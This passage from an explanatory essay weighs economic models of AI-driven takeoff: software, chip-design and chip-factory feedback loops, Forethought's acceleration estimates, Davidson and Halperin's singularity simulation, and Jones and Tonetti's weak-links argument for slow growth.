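Christiano's result requires machines that can do all the work, including building more machines. If people are still needed, doubling the machines less than doubles output. Suppose it raises output by a factor of 2^0.4, which is roughly what capital's share of income in America implies. The exponent in the last equation then falls from 1 + r to 0.4 + r, and runaway growth requires r to be above 0.6. The economy's r is well below that, which fits its long record of steady growth. Full automation would raise the 0.4 to 1, so growth could run away without any change in r. *Economic Growth under Transformative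 AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) likewise finds that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then replicate themselves.

Human history offers a partial precedent. A larger population could farm more land and invent better ways to farm it, which fed still more people. By the rough figures in Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, 60 years from 1.6 billion and 40 years from 3.2 billion.

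### Chip design, chip factories and revenue

Forethought separates two hardware loops from the software loop. In one, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them. In the other, AI and robots build more chip factories and produce more chips.

Forethought's estimate for chip design starts from an r of about 5, close to the value from Bloom and colleagues' data. That figure counts every input to hardware research, but AI would at first add only thinking. If thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, the loop gain is about 3. Better chips also let a company train more capable AI researchers, not just run more of them, which might roughly double the gain to about 6. Forethought then lowers it to about 4 because easy improvements are running out, and further because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.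 It concludes the gain is still well above one.

The argument for factories needs less data because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. The gain is therefore about one even if technology doesn't improve, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce raw materials could reduce it below one, but innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

The extra output that AI brings can pay for further research, which creates another, financial loop. Cunningham and colleagues add that this output can pay for computing power and data collection, easing shortages that would otherwise stop the software loop.

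### How two weak loops can accelerate together

Forethought combines feedback loops by adding up their gains. The amount of AI research labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by the quality and number of chips, so a percentage rise in any of them raises labour by the same percentage.

Suppose a 1% rise in total research improves software by 0.6% and chip design by 0.6%. If only the software loop is running, research labour rises by 0.6%, less than the 1% needed to keep total research doubling at the same pace. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 16 months and the tenth takes 12 years. The chip-design loop alone gives the same result. With both loops running, labour rises by 1.2%, so the second doubling takes ten months and the tenth takes less than four.

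The simple sum works when both improvements help all research equally, but in practice some sectors help each other more than others do. Davidson and Halperin, with Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, model the general case as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. They find that growth runs away if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

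For two sectors, this kind of condition is short enough to write out. Let a and b be the sectors' own loop gains, both below one. Let c be the percentage by which a 1% improvement in the second sector improves the first, and d the effect in the other direction. The pair accelerates if:

(1−a)·(1−b) < c·d

The left-hand side measures how far the two sectors fall short on their own, and the right-hand side measures how much they help each other. If all four numbers are 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.16 and the right-hand side is 0.36, so progress accelerates. If c and d fall to 0.3, the right-hand side is only 0.09 and progress doesn't accelerate. For a larger network, all the gains go in a square table, whose largest eigenvalue is the factor by which an improvement eventually grows on each trip round the network. Growth runs away if that factor is above one.

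### A singularity within six years

Davidson and Halperin also run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

A rough calculation shows how 5% could matter so much, using illustrative numbers that are not from the simulation. Suppose AI does 5% of chip research and 5% of the work in the rest of the economy, and software research consists only of thinking. A 1% rise in AI labour then raises chip research by 0.05%. If r for chips is 5, chips improve by 0.25%. The same rise in labour adds 0.05% to economic output, or about 0.08% once the economy has reinvested the gains, and this pays for 0.08% more chips. Together, these effects add 0.33 to the loop gain, so software's own gain has to be above only 0.67 instead of 1. Most of this increase comes from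 chip research, because its returns are so high.

New chips would help even more if AI research depends on experiments. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the software loop gain were low because they assumed a fixed supply of computing power and gave it two-thirds of the weight in research. If the supply grows with the rest of the loop, it limits research less.

The six-year figure rests on several strong assumptions. The six years start once software research is fully automated, not today. The figure extrapolates recent AI trends, and estimates of software progress alone range from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. A model can reach a literal singularity only if it has no final limit to technology and no fixed delay in its feedback loops. The simulation provides stronger evidence that a little automation elsewhere can push a strong software loop over the threshold than it does for the six-year timing.

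Bottlenecks reduce how much other sectors add to growth. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another and AI automates a fixed 5% of them, the contribution of that automation to the loop gain shrinks towards zero. In Davidson and Halperin's model, growth still runs away if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, so how fast the automated share rises matters more than its starting value.

### How likely is each loop to sustain acceleration?

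Forethought gives the following rough probabilities that progress would accelerate after full automation.

| Loop | By itself | Combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

Adding a loop can only raise the total gain, so the last column implies that in half of the cases where software alone falls short, progress would accelerate once AI also improved chip designs. That share rises to four-fifths once AI and robots also produce the chips.

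The combined figures would be higher if the loops succeeded or failed independently. The chance that at least one loop is strong enough would then be at least 82% for software and chip technology, and at least 96% for all three loops. Forethought's numbers are lower because some problems would weaken all three loops, such as extra intelligence hardly speeding up research.

These estimates are judgments from a research note that Forethought published for feedback, and they ignore regulation and other human decisions that could slow progress. The 65% estimate for chip technology is modest, given that the loop's estimated gain is around 4. It makes sense only if there is a substantial chance that that historical figure no longer applies, for instance because chips are close to their limits.

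### Why the stronger loops are slower

Better software needs only testing and a training run before it can help, whereas better chips must be manufactured and new factories must be built. The feedback loops most likely to sustain acceleration are therefore the slowest to complete.

A weak feedback loop can produce more improvement than a strong one for a long time if it is faster. Suppose the software and factory loops each start with a 1% improvement. The software loop has a gain of 0.8 and takes a month, while the factory loop has a gain of 1.5 and takes three years.

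| Time | Total gain from the software loop | Total gain from the factory loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.7% | 1% |
| 3 years | 5% | 2.5% |
| 6 years | 5% | 4.8% |
| 9 years | 5% | 8.1% |

The software loop delivers nearly all its benefit in the first year and then stops. The factory loop takes more than six years to overtake it, but keeps growing. So an early burst of software progress could fade, and growth could accelerate again years later as AI-designed chips and new factories arrive.

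Construction times also limit how far the later acceleration can go. Ord's Forethought paper shows that growth can't reach infinity unless the time each round of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Robots might cut the time to build a factory from years to months, but each further halving is likely to be harder than the last, because concrete has to set and machines have to be delivered.

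### The case for slow growth

Charles Jones, whose equation underlies most takeoff models, expects AI to raise economic growth slowly. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes his observation that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

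In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that production depends on "weak links", essential tasks that limit total output however well everything else goes. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. If AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of:

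(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of the economy that those tasks make up, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of the American economy. Infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, their preferred value. At that value, infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by just under a fifth. The result depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.75, infinite productivity in cognitive work would more than triple output.

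In a model where automation spreads over time, machines can do more of both production and research. The returns to research are only 1/3 in this model, but growth can still run away through a feedback loop in the wider economy. Φ (phi) measures the strength of that loop, and the threshold for runaway growth is Φ = 1.

| | Automation continues as in the past | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
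|---|---|---|
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person | 2% today, 2.5% in 2075 | 4.2% at the start, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Long-run result | Settles at 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

The long-run results assume that human labour's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If machines can never do some tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. They suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as caring for a confused patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building. With σ at 0.3 and people still doing the other 5% of tasks, automating 95% infinitely well would make the economy only 3.6 times as large.

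We could not tell in advance from growth data whether some tasks will always require humans. If automation continues as in the past, the growth paths with and without such tasks are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

These projections rest partly on shaky historical data. To find out when machines took over each task, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each had been automated in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". The measurement matters because Φ depends on how fast automation has been spreading. By their approximate formula, halving that rate would lower Φ from about 1 to about 0.6.

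### Which tasks does the loop need?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this model is a good account of the past but unlikely to persuade people who expect fast growth. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at whichever tasks were holding production back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, so it can't represent the software acceleration under debate. And it makes human labour the slow-growing input, whereas AI systems might become digital workers whose numbers grow with investment.

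The objection about digital workers is the most important of these, because it addresses the cause of the slow growth. But digital workers would help only with tasks they could do, and many of Jones and Tonetti's examples require a body or a human presence. Directed research has a similar problem, since a task may be a bottleneck because decades of well-paid effort have failed to automate it. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. Davidson and Halperin's model includes two of the extensions Coey asks for, separate research sectors and a feedback loop specific to AI, and it reaches a singularity within six years instead of several decades.

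The two sides also partly measure different things. Jones and Tonetti's weak links limit the output of the whole economy, but the hardware loops need only the tasks that go into chips, power plants and robots. A shortage of electricians would limit economic growth and delay a chip factory, whereas a shortage of kindergarten teachers would only limit economic growth. Jones's comparison with the 1970s fits this distinction, since computing power rose 100-million-fold while the economy's growth rate hardly changed.

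The chip industry depends on the wider economy for revenue. If AI adds only a fifth to the world's output, customers cannot pay for a thousandfold increase in chips at today's prices. The industry could still expand for years by taking a larger share of spending or by making each chip far more cheaply. So weak links elsewhere in the economy are a stronger objection to the revenue loop than to the chip-design loop, and they affect chip production mainly through the physical jobs that robots can't yet do.

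AI could have serious effects even while economic growth stays slow. Jones points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring forward its dangers, because someone who wants to do damage has to break only one link. An AI system with superhuman programming skills could help a criminal attack the financial system long before it visibly affected growth.
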